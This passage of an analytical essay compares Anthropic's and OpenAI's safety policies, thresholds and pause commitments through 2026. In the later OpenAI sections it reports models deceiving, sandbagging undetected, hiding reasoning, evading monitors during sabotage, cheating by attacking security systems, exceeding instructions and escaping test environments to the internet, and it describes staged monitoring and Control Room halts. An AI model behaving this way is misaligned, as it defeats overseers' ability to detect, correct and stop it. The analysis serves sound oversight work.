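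A few reluctant teams can undo everyone else's work. Suppose, for illustration, that six teams each have to do their part, and each has an 80 per cent chance of doing it properly. The chance that all six do so is 26 per cent (0.8^6). Raising each team's chance to 95 per cent would raise the chance for all six to 74 per cent. Karnofsky describes much the same problem. He thinks that without the policy, some people would have prioritised the work and others would not, and the models would have been easy to jailbreak.

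The policy gave everyone the same written goal. A team that did its share could expect others to do theirs, and nobody had to win another argument about biological weapons before asking a colleague for help. Anthropic had also put one person, the Responsible Scaling Officer, in charge of overseeing the policy, so teams that disagreed over an exemption had somebody to ask. The officer took part in many decisions that might weaken the filters and met regularly with staff from different departments. Karnofsky reported to the officer and advised teams that wanted to know what the ASL-3 standard required.

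Employees did not all have to agree that the danger was close. An engineer could think the filters premature and still install them properly, because the company had already made the decision and a colleague would check the work.

When Anthropic activated the safeguards, it wrote a report for its board and the public explaining why it believed it had met the standard. Karnofsky, who worked on the report, found that gathering the information in one place showed the company its biggest weaknesses. The report also affected later decisions, because when staff considered changing a filter or granting an exemption, someone would often point out that they would have to explain the change in the next update.

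The report made the safeguards harder to weaken, but staff could still change a filter without proving it was useless. They had to give a reason that other people could read. An honest team can do that when a filter has stopped being useful, so this requirement need not lead to the clutter that Rae's group complained about. It would still be wise to ask for reasons when somebody wants to add a filter.

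Karnofsky is confident that the policy made Anthropic's models harder to jailbreak. He is much less sure that this was worth the energy and attention it took. He worries about worse dangers than weapons advice to amateurs, and nine months after activating the safeguards Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He concedes that the researchers might have found something better to do than build the filters, but he thinks the company gained skills that it could use against worse dangers later.

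We can't test his main claim by comparing Anthropic with an identical company that had no policy. He acknowledges that Anthropic has carried out other projects that needed many departments, and its leaders might have pushed this one through without the policy. But he points out that blocking a few kinds of dangerous request is an odd goal for a business, and he has a strong impression that the policy made it a priority.

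### A security goal that people read differently

The same policy had a more mixed effect on information security. It led Anthropic to build up its security more aggressively, which Karnofsky thinks was good. But he describes confusion about what "ASL-3 security" meant. On one interpretation, the company could meet the standard without being very ambitious, while on another the standard was ambitious but not reasonably achievable. Staff can't coordinate around a goal when they disagree about whether they have nearly reached it or ever could.

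Much of the effort went into a handful of measures, especially limits on how quickly data could leave the company's systems. These limits make it harder to steal a model's weights, which are very large files. If the weights fill a terabyte and the limit is one megabyte a second, a thief would need more than eleven days to copy them, and security staff would have that long to notice. Karnofsky has mixed feelings about this focus, because the company might have reduced risk more with less impressive protection against a wider range of threats.

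He concluded that a public goal works best when it is ambitious but achievable. The jailbreak goal turned out to be both, but the security people expected ASL-4 to require was far from achievable. Anthropic had set these goals by working out what would make the risk low, without first asking whether its staff could meet them. When it set goals in 2026, it asked who would have to take part and whether they thought the work was feasible.

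Letting the people who must do the work judge what is feasible is risky, since they have every reason to choose something comfortable. Karnofsky answers that demanding huge sacrifices for a modest gain in safety causes a backlash and damages the policy's credibility. Rae's group makes a similar argument about clutter. The warning is fair, but a goal that staff find achievable may still be too weak for the danger, however well they cooperate.

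### Making it somebody's job

Other fields offer better evidence on whether putting somebody in charge helps. *Best Practices or Best Guesses* (Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, 2006) compared three ways American employers had tried to get more women and Black people into management. Some employers had made particular people responsible for the goal, for example by appointing diversity staff or setting up a task force. Others had trained managers to recognise their biases or given them feedback. A third approach was to reduce the isolation of women and minority workers through mentoring and networking.

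The researchers had data on 708 private workplaces from 1971 to 2002. Assigning responsibility led to the broadest gains, mentoring and networking had modest effects, and training and feedback for managers did the least. Training worked better where the employer had also made someone responsible. That makes sense, because people return from training to the same deadlines, and if nobody is responsible, nobody will ask them what they have changed. A task force can also include managers from several departments, who then carry out its decisions in those departments. Anthropic's officer worked in a similar way, through regular meetings with different teams.

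Employers chose their own programmes, so those that appointed someone may already have cared more about the result. The comparison with AI safety is also loose, because anyone can count the women in management at the end of the year, but a company has to stage attacks to find out whether its filters work. If nobody stages them, the person in charge may produce documents to show that the job is worth having. One union representative told Lim and colleagues that safety departments turn out glossy procedures "to justify their existence". A named owner therefore needs a way to check whether the measure works, as well as the authority to make other people help.

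## Does waiting for a capability threshold avoid the problem?

A company could avoid many of these quarrels by promising to install filters once tests show that a model has reached a dangerous level of ability. It would then not have to ask engineers to install filters they consider premature.

Nick Joseph, a co-founder of Anthropic who led the first stage of its model training, defended this approach in an interview with 80,000 Hours in May 2024. He said that if he expected dangerous models in two years and they took ten, the company would not put costly safeguards in place until it needed them. Like the Carnegie Endowment, he thought that people who disagree about when dangerous models will arrive could still agree on what should trigger the safeguards.

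METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) makes much the same case. METR, the testing group formerly called ARC Evals, expected development to stop if models became dangerous and to continue if the fears proved overblown, provided that "the evaluations are sufficiently accurate!" The whole scheme depends on that condition, though METR put it in brackets.

A capability threshold also gives safety staff a deadline. Repenning and Sterman's engineer complained that nobody gets credit for preventing problems, but under a policy like Anthropic's, a safety team can at least get credit for a launch, because the model can't be released until its safeguards work. Joseph said that someone from one of the safety teams asked him about once a week when the company would reach ASL-3. The deadline depended on what the model could do, so the teams had no fixed date to work towards, and if they missed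 it they would hold up the whole company. About 8 per cent of Anthropic's staff worked on security at the time.

### Does acting early cost credibility?

Joseph also had a reason for not acting sooner. A company that applied extreme caution to harmless models would lose the benefits of using them and probably "alienate a lot of people", who would think it was crazy. Fewer people might then listen when the danger was real.

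People in AI often cite GPT-2 as an example. In February 2019, OpenAI announced a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, but released only the smallest of four versions. It feared that people would use the larger ones to produce fake news, impersonate others in email or flood social media with abuse. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI released the other versions in stages, publishing the largest nine months after the first. Some researchers accused the company of exaggerating the danger to get publicity. By the end of the staged release, OpenAI had found minimal evidence of misuse.

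The delay looks premature now, but OpenAI did use the time. Four outside institutions studied questions such as how terrorists might use GPT-2 and whether software could detect its writing. OpenAI also watched online forums where people discussed misusing the model. Most of these people had little technical understanding, and their interest had faded by the middle of May. OpenAI thought that press coverage of its announcement had attracted them, so its warning about misuse may have prompted some of their interest.

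The lack of known misuse proves little either way, because OpenAI couldn't easily see what governments or skilled criminals were doing, and the delay may have prevented some harm. The delay probably couldn't have worked for much longer, because students at two universities independently recreated GPT-2, and one group published its version.

There is also little sign that OpenAI's caution with GPT-2 discredited such precautions. Other developers took similar steps at the time. The researchers who built the Grover model released it in stages, and Hugging Face held back some of its own models. In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), Solaiman acknowledged that OpenAI's staged release had caused debate, but noted that others still recommended the method. She had led the OpenAI study, so she was not a neutral judge. Even so, GPT-2 is a poor example of early caution undermining later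 caution.

Researchers who study weather warnings have much more data on the same worry. About three in four tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms. Simmons and Sutter estimated in 2009 that tornadoes killed between 12 and 29 per cent more people where the false alarm rate was one standard deviation higher. But in 2019 JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto reported that, among 4,162 people surveyed in the southeastern states, a county's actual false alarm rate did not predict whether residents took shelter. People who believed false alarms were more common were, if anything, more likely to take shelter.

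These results are hard to reconcile. The surveys relied on what people said they did, which may be more sensible than what they actually do at night. The casualty figures measure actual outcomes, but places with many false alarms may differ from others in ways the researchers couldn't fully adjust for.

People might be less patient with false alarms from AI companies, even if they keep trusting tornado warnings after many false ones. Responding to a tornado warning takes most people less than an hour, and people in Oklahoma already know that tornadoes are real. A company that delays a product for months because of a danger nobody has seen needs much more trust from its staff and customers.

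Waiting for a threshold doesn't remove this risk, because tests can raise false alarms too. METR listed this among the weaknesses of its own proposal, saying it wasn't sure anyone could build tests that reliably catch early signs of danger without constantly raising false alarms.

### When does the work have to start?

A company that waits may also run out of time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safeguard takes 12 months to build, that the company's models will cross the danger threshold 6 to 18 months from now, and that its tests will detect this 3 months late.

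| Models cross the threshold in | Work must start | If work starts today, the safeguard is | If work starts when tests reveal the crossing, it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 6 months ago | 6 months late | 15 months late |
| 12 months | Today | On time | 15 months late |
| 18 months | 6 months from now | 6 months early | 15 months late |

A company that waits for its tests to reveal the danger will be 15 months late, because detection takes 3 months and building the safeguard takes 12. If the danger is equally likely to arrive on any date in the range, a company that starts building today has an even chance of being ready in time. To be certain of being ready, it would have had to start six months ago, when many of its staff would have called the work premature.

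The company could instead promise to stop using the model, and stop developing stronger ones, until the safeguard is ready. That would cut the dangerous period from 15 months to 3, but the pause would last a year. If the company's managers expected to keep the promise, they would want to avoid the pause, so they would start building the safeguard early anyway.

Anthropic's answer was to set its warning threshold well below the dangerous level of capability. Joseph called the dangerous abilities "red lines" and the easier tests that a model should pass first "yellow lines". He said it would be really scary if a week of training could take a model from one to the other. In the invented example, models need to reach the yellow line 15 months before the red one, which leaves 3 months for the late tests and 12 for building. If the red line is 6 months away, they passed the yellow line 9 months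 ago. They have already passed it whenever the red line is less than 15 months away, which is three quarters of the possible range.

A model that has just reached the yellow line is still harmless, because the line is deliberately set below the level at which models become dangerous. So the company has to begin expensive work against a danger that does not exist yet. Its conditional commitment has become a precaution ahead of need, and sceptical staff can object to it on the same grounds as before.

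However, the company can choose which part of the work to do early. Suppose research, hiring and design take the first nine of the 12 months, and connecting the filters to the systems that customers use takes the last three. Customers and product teams will mainly notice the last three months. If the company does the first nine months of work now, it will later need only three months to install the safeguard, and can wait for better evidence before it blocks anyone's requests.

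The drawback of waiting is that nobody learns how the safeguard performs in daily use. For this reason, Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Joseph, raised the possibility of practising with future safeguards on current models. Joseph agreed that Anthropic had to plan ahead, and said it did safety research for several levels beyond the next one, but he thought heavy safeguards on harmless models would cost too much.

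### Which side of the line?

In May 2025, Anthropic couldn't tell whether its new model, Claude Opus 4, had definitively crossed the threshold for help with chemical and biological weapons, so it activated the ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic called this "a precautionary and provisional action" in its announcement, which *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* quotes.

Anthropic later wrote that its thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the biology tests that staff could run quickly, so the company could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low. It could not make a strong case that the risk was high either, because a model can pass a test of biological knowledge without being able to guide a novice through making a weapon.

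A better test is to give some novices access to a model, give others none, and see how many in each group can do the laboratory work. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that developers have released stronger models by the time the trials finish.

A trial like this could easily fail to settle the matter. If 20 novices work with a model and 20 without, and three succeed in the first group and one in the second, the model may have tripled a novice's chance of success, which would be alarming. But even if the model gave no help, four successes would split at least this unevenly in its favour about 30 per cent of the time.

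Other companies had the same difficulty. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices who wanted to make biological weapons. It also warns that models have become better at recognising when they are being tested, so testers may miss a dangerous ability. Joseph had worried about a worse case, in which a model deliberately hides its abilities to avoid being restricted.

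When the evidence is this unclear, the burden of proof largely determines when a company adds safeguards. A company that must add them unless it can show that the risk is low will usually do so early, sometimes unnecessarily, while one that must add them only after showing that the risk is high may do so far too late. Anthropic took the cautious course in 2025, when the safeguards were feasible and not too burdensome for the company.

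But METR and Anthropic had hoped that thresholds would also help persuade other companies and governments to act. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Karnofsky writes that he was wrong to imagine a single line that companies would cross early enough to prevent serious risk but late enough to make a convincing case for action. He describes a "grey zone" in which a company can't show that its models are safe or persuade others that they are dangerous. He expects Anthropic to be in this zone for a long time.

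### When a test result costs too much

Anthropic's next level of safeguards, ASL-4, would have been far more burdensome. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, its policy would require it to pause or slow down unilaterally. Karnofsky thought this could be extremely damaging to the company and bring the public little benefit. He describes feeling enormous pressure, as the company tried to prepare for ASL-4, to conclude that the models lacked the relevant abilities or that the safeguards were on track.

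Karnofsky doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable judgements. He may be right, but he is assessing his own colleagues' decisions, and people often can't tell how much pressure has influenced them. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point out that if a company has good reason not to declare a threshold, outsiders may get a misleading picture of the risk.

Pressure can make a company less likely to declare that a model has crossed a threshold, even if nobody lies. Suppose the decision depends on five uncertain judgements, such as whether a failed test was due to the model or the tester, and the company declares a crossing if at least three favour one. If each judgement has a 60 per cent chance of favouring a crossing, the company will declare one about 68 per cent of the time. If pressure lowers each chance to 45 per cent, that falls to about 41 per cent, though each judgement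 may still seem reasonable.

Anthropic relied heavily on staff judgement to assess whether its models could automate AI research. Under the policy in force until February 2026, once a model could fully replace an entry-level researcher who worked remotely, the company had to make a written case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, did so well on most of the automated tests that they no longer helped to rule out that it had reached this threshold. According to the model's system card, a report on its abilities and safety tests, Anthropic mainly relied on a survey of 16 employees. None of them thought the company could turn the model into such a replacement within three months by building better tools around it.

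Staff who work with a model are well placed to judge this, but these 16 also worked for the company that would have to act on their answer, and many probably owned shares in the company. The sample was also small. Even if Anthropic had chosen the 16 at random, up to about one in six of its staff could have disagreed with them, by the same 95 per cent rule as for the car radios.

Outside testers would have less reason to favour a convenient answer. Joseph told 80,000 Hours that he would feel more comfortable if an external group decided whether a model was too dangerous, but that there was no established profession of AI auditors. He also said that Anthropic needed its best researchers to help with the tests, because a tester who doesn't try hard enough will underestimate the model. That makes it hard to keep people with a stake in the result out of the testing.

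### Safeguards that nobody can build yet

Anthropic never fully defined ASL-4, but people generally understood it to require protecting model weights from government hackers. According to Karnofsky, the company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance its models would cross the relevant thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to build that protection in time unless Anthropic paused, perhaps for years, or focused so heavily on security that the effect would be much like a pause.

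The urgency that staff had felt about ASL-3 disappeared. They could try long shots, which would probably waste a lot of effort, or improve security gradually and hope that the requirement did not apply soon. The threat of a delay motivates people only when they can do something to prevent it. It is an excellent reason for a team to work hard for a year if that would raise its chance of being ready from 20 to 70 per cent, but the team will reasonably spend the year on something else if the chance would rise only from zero to 1 per cent.

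Karnofsky helped promote this kind of requirement in 2023. He assumed that companies would object to anything they couldn't achieve, and that some goals would turn out easier than they looked. He already doubted that anyone could protect model weights from governments if powerful AI came very soon. But he thought it was worth agreeing that companies should protect them, starting work, and trying to "figure something out" later.

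The evidence that Anthropic couldn't meet the requirement is weaker than it first appears. Anthropic and Karnofsky both cite a report in which the research organisation RAND called its highest security level, SL5, "currently not possible". SL5 is meant to stop top-priority operations by the world's most capable attackers. Williams and Freund equate the old ASL-4 security standard with SL4, the level below. SL4 would still be very difficult to reach, and Karnofsky may well be right that two years was too short, but RAND's statement about SL5 doesn't show that.

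### Is an unreachable requirement a reason to stop?

Critics reply that if a company can't make a model safe enough, it should stop, which is what the requirement was meant to ensure. METR thought in 2023 that some abilities might call for protections far beyond anything available, and that a company could commit to pausing indefinitely until it had them. Joseph had also said that Anthropic should stop training its models if they were catastrophically dangerous and it didn't know how to secure them. On this view, dropping a safeguard because it is too hard defeats the purpose of deciding in advance.

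Karnofsky answers that a pause by one company probably wouldn't make the world safer. He thinks some rivals are close behind and would treat it as an opportunity. He also doesn't expect it to work as a warning. Anthropic would probably still be in the grey zone, so it would look "deluded and over-alarmist", and its rivals could raise money and recruit staff more easily. He argues that a company in the lead is more credible when it asks everyone to slow down, just as a winning chess player is more credible when offering a draw. He accepts that pausing alone may one day be right, but doesn't trust anybody to write down the right conditions now.

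This old worry about lost credibility is more damaging here, because conditional commitments were supposed to solve it by getting sceptics to agree in advance on what counted as danger. If a company reaches its own threshold and still can't convince them, the agreement hasn't achieved much.

Karnofsky's argument depends on untested predictions about rivals and governments. Williams and Freund agree that a company acting alone risks falling behind, but they think a pause would have been a credible sign that Anthropic took the risks seriously and might have led others to act. Other critics object that Karnofsky treats the political climate as beyond AI companies' influence, when their leaders help create it and could publicly argue for a general pause.

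METR had also suggested a middle course for a company that had tried everything else while rivals were creating unacceptable risks. It could continue if it told its staff, its board and the government that its own work was no longer safe. Karnofsky now thinks this overestimated how clearly tests would reveal the danger. He expects that if a company made such an announcement in the current climate, nobody would act, and other developers would learn that they could drop their commitments when they became inconvenient.

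If he is right about the grey zone, a company that promises to pause whenever it can't show its models are safe may have to stay paused for years before it can persuade anyone else to pause too. That promise is much larger than it seemed in 2023, and Anthropic removed it in February 2026.

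## What did AI companies do when their thresholds came near?

The promise that Anthropic removed came from its first Responsible Scaling Policy, of September 2023. The company committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its models outgrew the safeguards it could provide. A footnote allowed one exception. Anthropic might loosen its restrictions, after consulting governments, if something like a rogue state was building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The board could also amend the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of Anthropic's directors, as long as the company published each change before acting on it.

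The second version, in October 2024, added a broader exception. If another developer passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, because its contribution to the danger would be small. It would have to acknowledge the overall risk and urge the US government to regulate. OpenAI added its clause about rivals six months later, with the same reasoning.

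### Two thresholds at Anthropic

Anthropic mostly passed its first serious test, in May 2025. It activated the ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4 even though it could not tell whether the model had crossed the threshold for help with weapons.

Eight days earlier, though, Anthropic had made the security half of ASL-3 easier to satisfy. Until then, the standard against theft of model weights had covered all insiders except "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as a very skilled employee working for a foreign government. Version 2.2 of the policy excluded any insider who was either sophisticated or state-compromised. Anthropic describes this as a minor revision.

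Anthropic may have been right that the old standard was too strict, since people who already have access are very hard to stop. The timing also has an innocent explanation, because staff tend to find out what a clause requires when they have to certify that they meet it. But the company reached that conclusion just as the standard was about to apply, and outsiders could not tell whether it was correcting a mistake or weakening the standard for convenience.

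The next threshold concerned AI research. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic ruled that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, so the company did not have to make a written case about the risks.

Anthropic published a report much like this anyway. When it launched the previous model, Opus 4.5, it had promised to assess the risk of sabotage by every later model that was clearly more capable. So in mid-February Anthropic was doing more than its policy strictly required, and two weeks later it replaced the policy.

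### What replaced the promise to pause

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Most of the more demanding safeguards for very capable models are now recommendations for the industry. Anthropic still promises to delay development, but now only if its leaders think both that the company is ahead of its rivals and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

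The company gave three reasons. Its tests could no longer show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Governments had become more interested in winning the AI race than in regulating it. And the safeguards for the highest levels might be impossible for any company to put in place alone.

Anthropic publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap in place of the old requirements. The roadmap lists goals, and Anthropic publicly grades its own progress on them. It also publishes Risk Reports every three to six months that estimate the risk from all the models it has released. Outside experts review these reports in some circumstances.

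The main difference is that when a safeguard isn't ready, Anthropic has to give itself a poor grade, whereas the old policy required it to stop training. A poor grade is embarrassing, and Karnofsky's experience with the ASL-3 report suggests that staff do take trouble to avoid having to explain themselves in public. But a bad report doesn't delay a launch, and a company can survive a lot of embarrassment.

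The choice of goals also matters. By 2 April, five weeks after the rewrite, Anthropic had already met two of its goals by launching a set of "moonshot" research projects and writing an internal report on how changes to its data retention could improve its safeguards. Launching a project is a fairly easy goal, because a company can meet it whether or not the project works. Meyer and Rowan would have called this counting activity instead of results. To its credit, Anthropic then replaced that goal with more detailed ones for the projects themselves.

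### Three revisions in three months

Anthropic revised the new policy three times by the end of May. It says version 3.1, dated 2 April, changed nothing significant, but one clarification in it affects when a threshold applies.

Version 3.0 had described AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers noticed that this could mean doubling the speed at which AI improves or doubling the productivity of the people who work on it. Anthropic confirmed that it meant the speed of improvement.

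Doubling researchers' productivity can fall well short of doubling the pace of AI progress. Suppose half of AI progress comes from researchers' ideas and half from bigger computers. Doubling the researchers' productivity would then speed up progress by only 50 per cent (0.5 × 2 + 0.5 = 1.5), and they would have to become three times as productive to double its pace (0.5 × 3 + 0.5 = 2). The real proportions are unknown, but as long as computers contribute something, a model will reach the threshold later on Anthropic's reading, which requires progress to double, than on the reading that requires only productivity to double.

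Version 3.1 also states that Anthropic remains free to pause development whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate, even if the policy doesn't require one, but every company has that freedom, with or without a safety policy.

The most substantial change came in version 3.2, on 29 April. It lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers, and it entitles the Trust to regular briefings. Without the approval requirement, the company's managers could have chosen the reviewers of their work themselves. Version 3.3, on 26 May, revised the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons and the rules for updating a single model's risk assessment between reports. It was still the latest version at the start of July.

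### Had Anthropic promised to pause?

Critics, including Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, say Anthropic's staff had presented the policy as binding. Karnofsky says a unilateral pause was never the aim.

Good evidence supports the critics' account of what people were told. Nick Joseph had spoken publicly in 2024 of stopping training. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft the policy, argued in a 2023 essay, *RSPs are pauses done right*, that people who wanted a pause in AI development should support policies like Anthropic's. Karnofsky himself wrote the Carnegie Endowment's paper on if-then commitments, which include a promise to delay.

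Karnofsky can still be right about the aim. The people who designed these policies wanted companies to build safeguards, and they hoped that the prospect of a pause would make them do it. But that prospect can motivate a company only if its leaders believe they would pause if they had to. If Anthropic's leaders never expected to pause alone, the threat was weaker than staff and outsiders had reason to think.

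The written policy partly supports each side. It used the words "we commit," which a reader in 2023 could fairly take at face value. But it also included a procedure for the board to change it, which Anthropic seems to have followed. Anthropic had also never declared that a model had passed the point at which the company would have to pause, so it did not break the rule while the rule was in force.

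That defence would be stronger if Anthropic had used the exception it already had. Since October 2024, its policy had allowed it to lower its safeguards if a rival crossed a threshold without equivalent ones. By rewriting the policy instead, Anthropic avoided having to show that a rival's model had crossed a threshold, when it could hardly tell whether its own models had. It also avoided having to say publicly how dangerous the situation was.

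How much this matters depends on who had relied on the promise. Someone who relied on it when deciding to join Anthropic, or to stop campaigning for a legal pause, lost something that following the amendment procedure correctly doesn't restore. An investor who had read the amendment clause has less reason to complain.

### OpenAI's rule for a Critical model

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 has a one-line rule for models at the Critical level, repeated for each type of risk. OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has "specified" the safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

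Read literally, this would let the company carry on as soon as it had written down the safeguards a Critical model needs, before it had built any of them. Other, stricter passages require safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm while a Critical model is still in development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. They also call for extreme caution with models that OpenAI forecasts will reach that level.

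OpenAI had no such model in April 2025, and wrote that it expected to update the framework again before it did.

On the night of 6 August 2026, the company concluded that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused all internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments and better protection for the model's weights. Work that already met them continued. The company also began to monitor every use of Astra as an agent, including during training.

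Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests the Astra delay may have been the first time a leading developer publicly slowed a model specifically because of its hacking ability.

### How far did the slowdown go?

Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a wider slowdown. The company had halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while it ran smaller ones and looked for evidence that the models were behaving as intended. A significant number of other Astra jobs also remained paused because OpenAI, which moved safety research first, had not yet moved them to more secure systems.

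The new monitoring works in stages. Simple detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token, or fragment of text, it produces. They pass anything suspicious to slower and more expensive automated investigators, which review the model's reasoning and its full sequence of actions. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. When a model has probably broken through an important security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, which are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

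In June, the staff on call traced suspicious activity to OpenAI's agents and let the test continue. The new procedure would have required them to stop the test unless they had a conclusive reason to let it continue.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing power used to run the monitored models, though the figure varies widely between jobs. A company mainly interested in appearances could have chosen a precaution that used less.

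OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August. On 1 September it announced that Astra met the Critical threshold, and on 3 September it released the model, 27 days after first announcing that it might meet that threshold. At first, only a small group of testers had access to its most advanced hacking abilities. Fortune (2026) reports that the US government was among them.

### Did OpenAI keep to its own wording?

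OpenAI stopped the parts of Astra's development that fell short of its new requirements, while some training and testing continued.

Whether that broke the rule depends on when the rule began to apply. If it began on 7 August, OpenAI had to have specified a Critical standard by then or stop everything. OpenAI wrote on 18 August that it had "defined and started implementing" stronger requirements "over the subsequent weeks" after the Hugging Face incident. The statement doesn't show how many of those requirements existed on 7 August. If the rule began to apply only with the formal finding on 1 September, the company had its safeguards ready and never had to halt.

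Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) at least partly took the first view, describing the August slowdown as something the framework required. The second view is more convenient for OpenAI because it lets a developer delay the obligation by delaying the finding. But OpenAI didn't take advantage of this. Like Anthropic in May 2025, it acted when it could not rule out the danger, and it did so the morning after reaching that conclusion.

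OpenAI probably stayed within the wording of its framework, but that wording would have been difficult to violate because the company itself decides whether a model is Critical, what a Critical standard contains and whether its safeguards are sufficient. Its Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, which leadership can reject, and a board committee oversees the process.

OpenAI restarted the large training run for future versions of Astra four days before announcing that Astra was Critical. OpenAI says that the new security requirements were in place by then, but there was no published standard that outsiders could use to check this.

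The framework also addresses a problem OpenAI disclosed on the day of release. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra was harder to monitor than the model before it. It had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to include anything incriminating there. When testers told it to do badly on purpose in an evaluation, it could do so undetected, and it sometimes evaded the company's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage.

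If a model at the High or Critical level can undermine its safeguards, the framework's suggested response is to make the case for those safeguards "robust to the discovered capability". OpenAI argued that Astra had little tendency to misbehave. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it set off about half as many serious warnings as its predecessor. OpenAI also gave models extremely hard hacking problems and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. The earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried this in 56 per cent of tests, while Astra did not try it in any.

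Those are large improvements, but the first figure came from monitors, and Astra is better than its predecessor at getting past monitors. The second result is more reassuring, because an attack on a planted target can be observed without reading the model's reasoning. Even so, a model might leave the target alone because it can tell it is being tested. OpenAI acknowledged that it needs ways to check a model's behaviour beyond reading its written reasoning.

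Following OpenAI's rule took a few weeks and some computing power, while Anthropic's leaders expected theirs to require a pause of perhaps years. OpenAI has not yet had to decide whether it would stop for that long, and its framework gives it several ways to avoid that decision. It would therefore be unfair to conclude that OpenAI kept its word where Anthropic did not.

### The missing rewrite

OpenAI had expected, but had not promised, to update its framework before it had a Critical model. The update did not come in time, so the company judged Astra by the April 2025 version. The only instructions for the most dangerous level were therefore those OpenAI had written when that level was still hypothetical.

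On 18 August OpenAI announced that it would "evolve" its Preparedness Framework to cover training as well as release. Six weeks later, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any large reinforcement learning run, and said it was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". OpenAI posted no new Preparedness Framework on its *Safety* news page between 7 October and 9 November. In mid-November it rated its next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, on the old scale of High and Critical.

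On 18 November OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which revises some of its precautions. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, a model must now pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before its public release. Teams of OpenAI's own models try to break out of the test environments. A system called Control Room can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt, and the most capable research models also stop if Control Room becomes unavailable. Like the chirp of a smoke alarm with a low battery, this makes the safeguard's failure hard to overlook, because work with those models stops.

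OpenAI's practice had therefore become stricter than its formal rules. Decoupling is usually the reverse, with impressive rules and lax practice. Good practice is better to have than good rules, but if OpenAI ever drops a requirement that was never in its framework, outsiders may not find out, because there will be no rule to repeal.

### A model that OpenAI did not release

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but on 28 September it confirmed that it would not, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what people had asked it to do without checking back.

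Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that people expected GPT-6.1 Astra to be a big improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially in doing tasks without human help. A model that works for hours unsupervised is more useful but also does more damage if it ignores its instructions, so the failure affected the main thing OpenAI had to sell.

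By the standard set out at the beginning, this test was no ritual. It produced an unwelcome result and the company changed its plans.

OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of how it behaved, however, not because it reached a capability threshold. The company had already released one model at the Critical level for hacking, and reaching that level would not have kept another off the market. The framework does allow for a decision based on behavior, because a developer can defend a dangerous model partly by showing that it has few signs of "deception or scheming", and OpenAI could not have made that argument for Astra. But the framework gives no figure for how much deception is too much. OpenAI set that standard itself, and outsiders learned that it existed when a model failed to meet it.

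OpenAI also gave up less by shelving the model than it might have. It had released GPT-6 Astra at the start of the month and two other GPT-6 models the week before, so its customers already had new products. The decision would be more impressive if a company made it when its best model was a year old and a rival had just overtaken it.

In the same weeks, on 20 September, OpenAI's monitors caught a research model exploiting a configuration error to reach the internet while its access was still limited. The company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. It had been much slower to discover the Hugging Face break-in, and its written framework had not changed between the two incidents.

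### Did the rule or the break-in cause the change?

Explaining Astra's delay, an OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune that "everything was paused after Hugging Face" and that the company then took extra time to make sure the launch was safe. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, also described the slowdown as a response to a model's escape from its test environment. In its own announcement on 7 August, OpenAI gave only the framework as its reason and mentioned Hugging Face only to say that Astra had not been involved.

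Taking the measures one at a time helps to separate the two causes:

| Measure | Reason OpenAI gave |
|---|---|
| Paused research runs in which models could execute code or use tools with internet access | The break-in, "immediately" after it |
| Two-week halt in reinforcement learning | Both causes in August; in September OpenAI dated it to after the break-in |
| Largest training run on hold until 28 August | Stronger safety and security requirements after both events |
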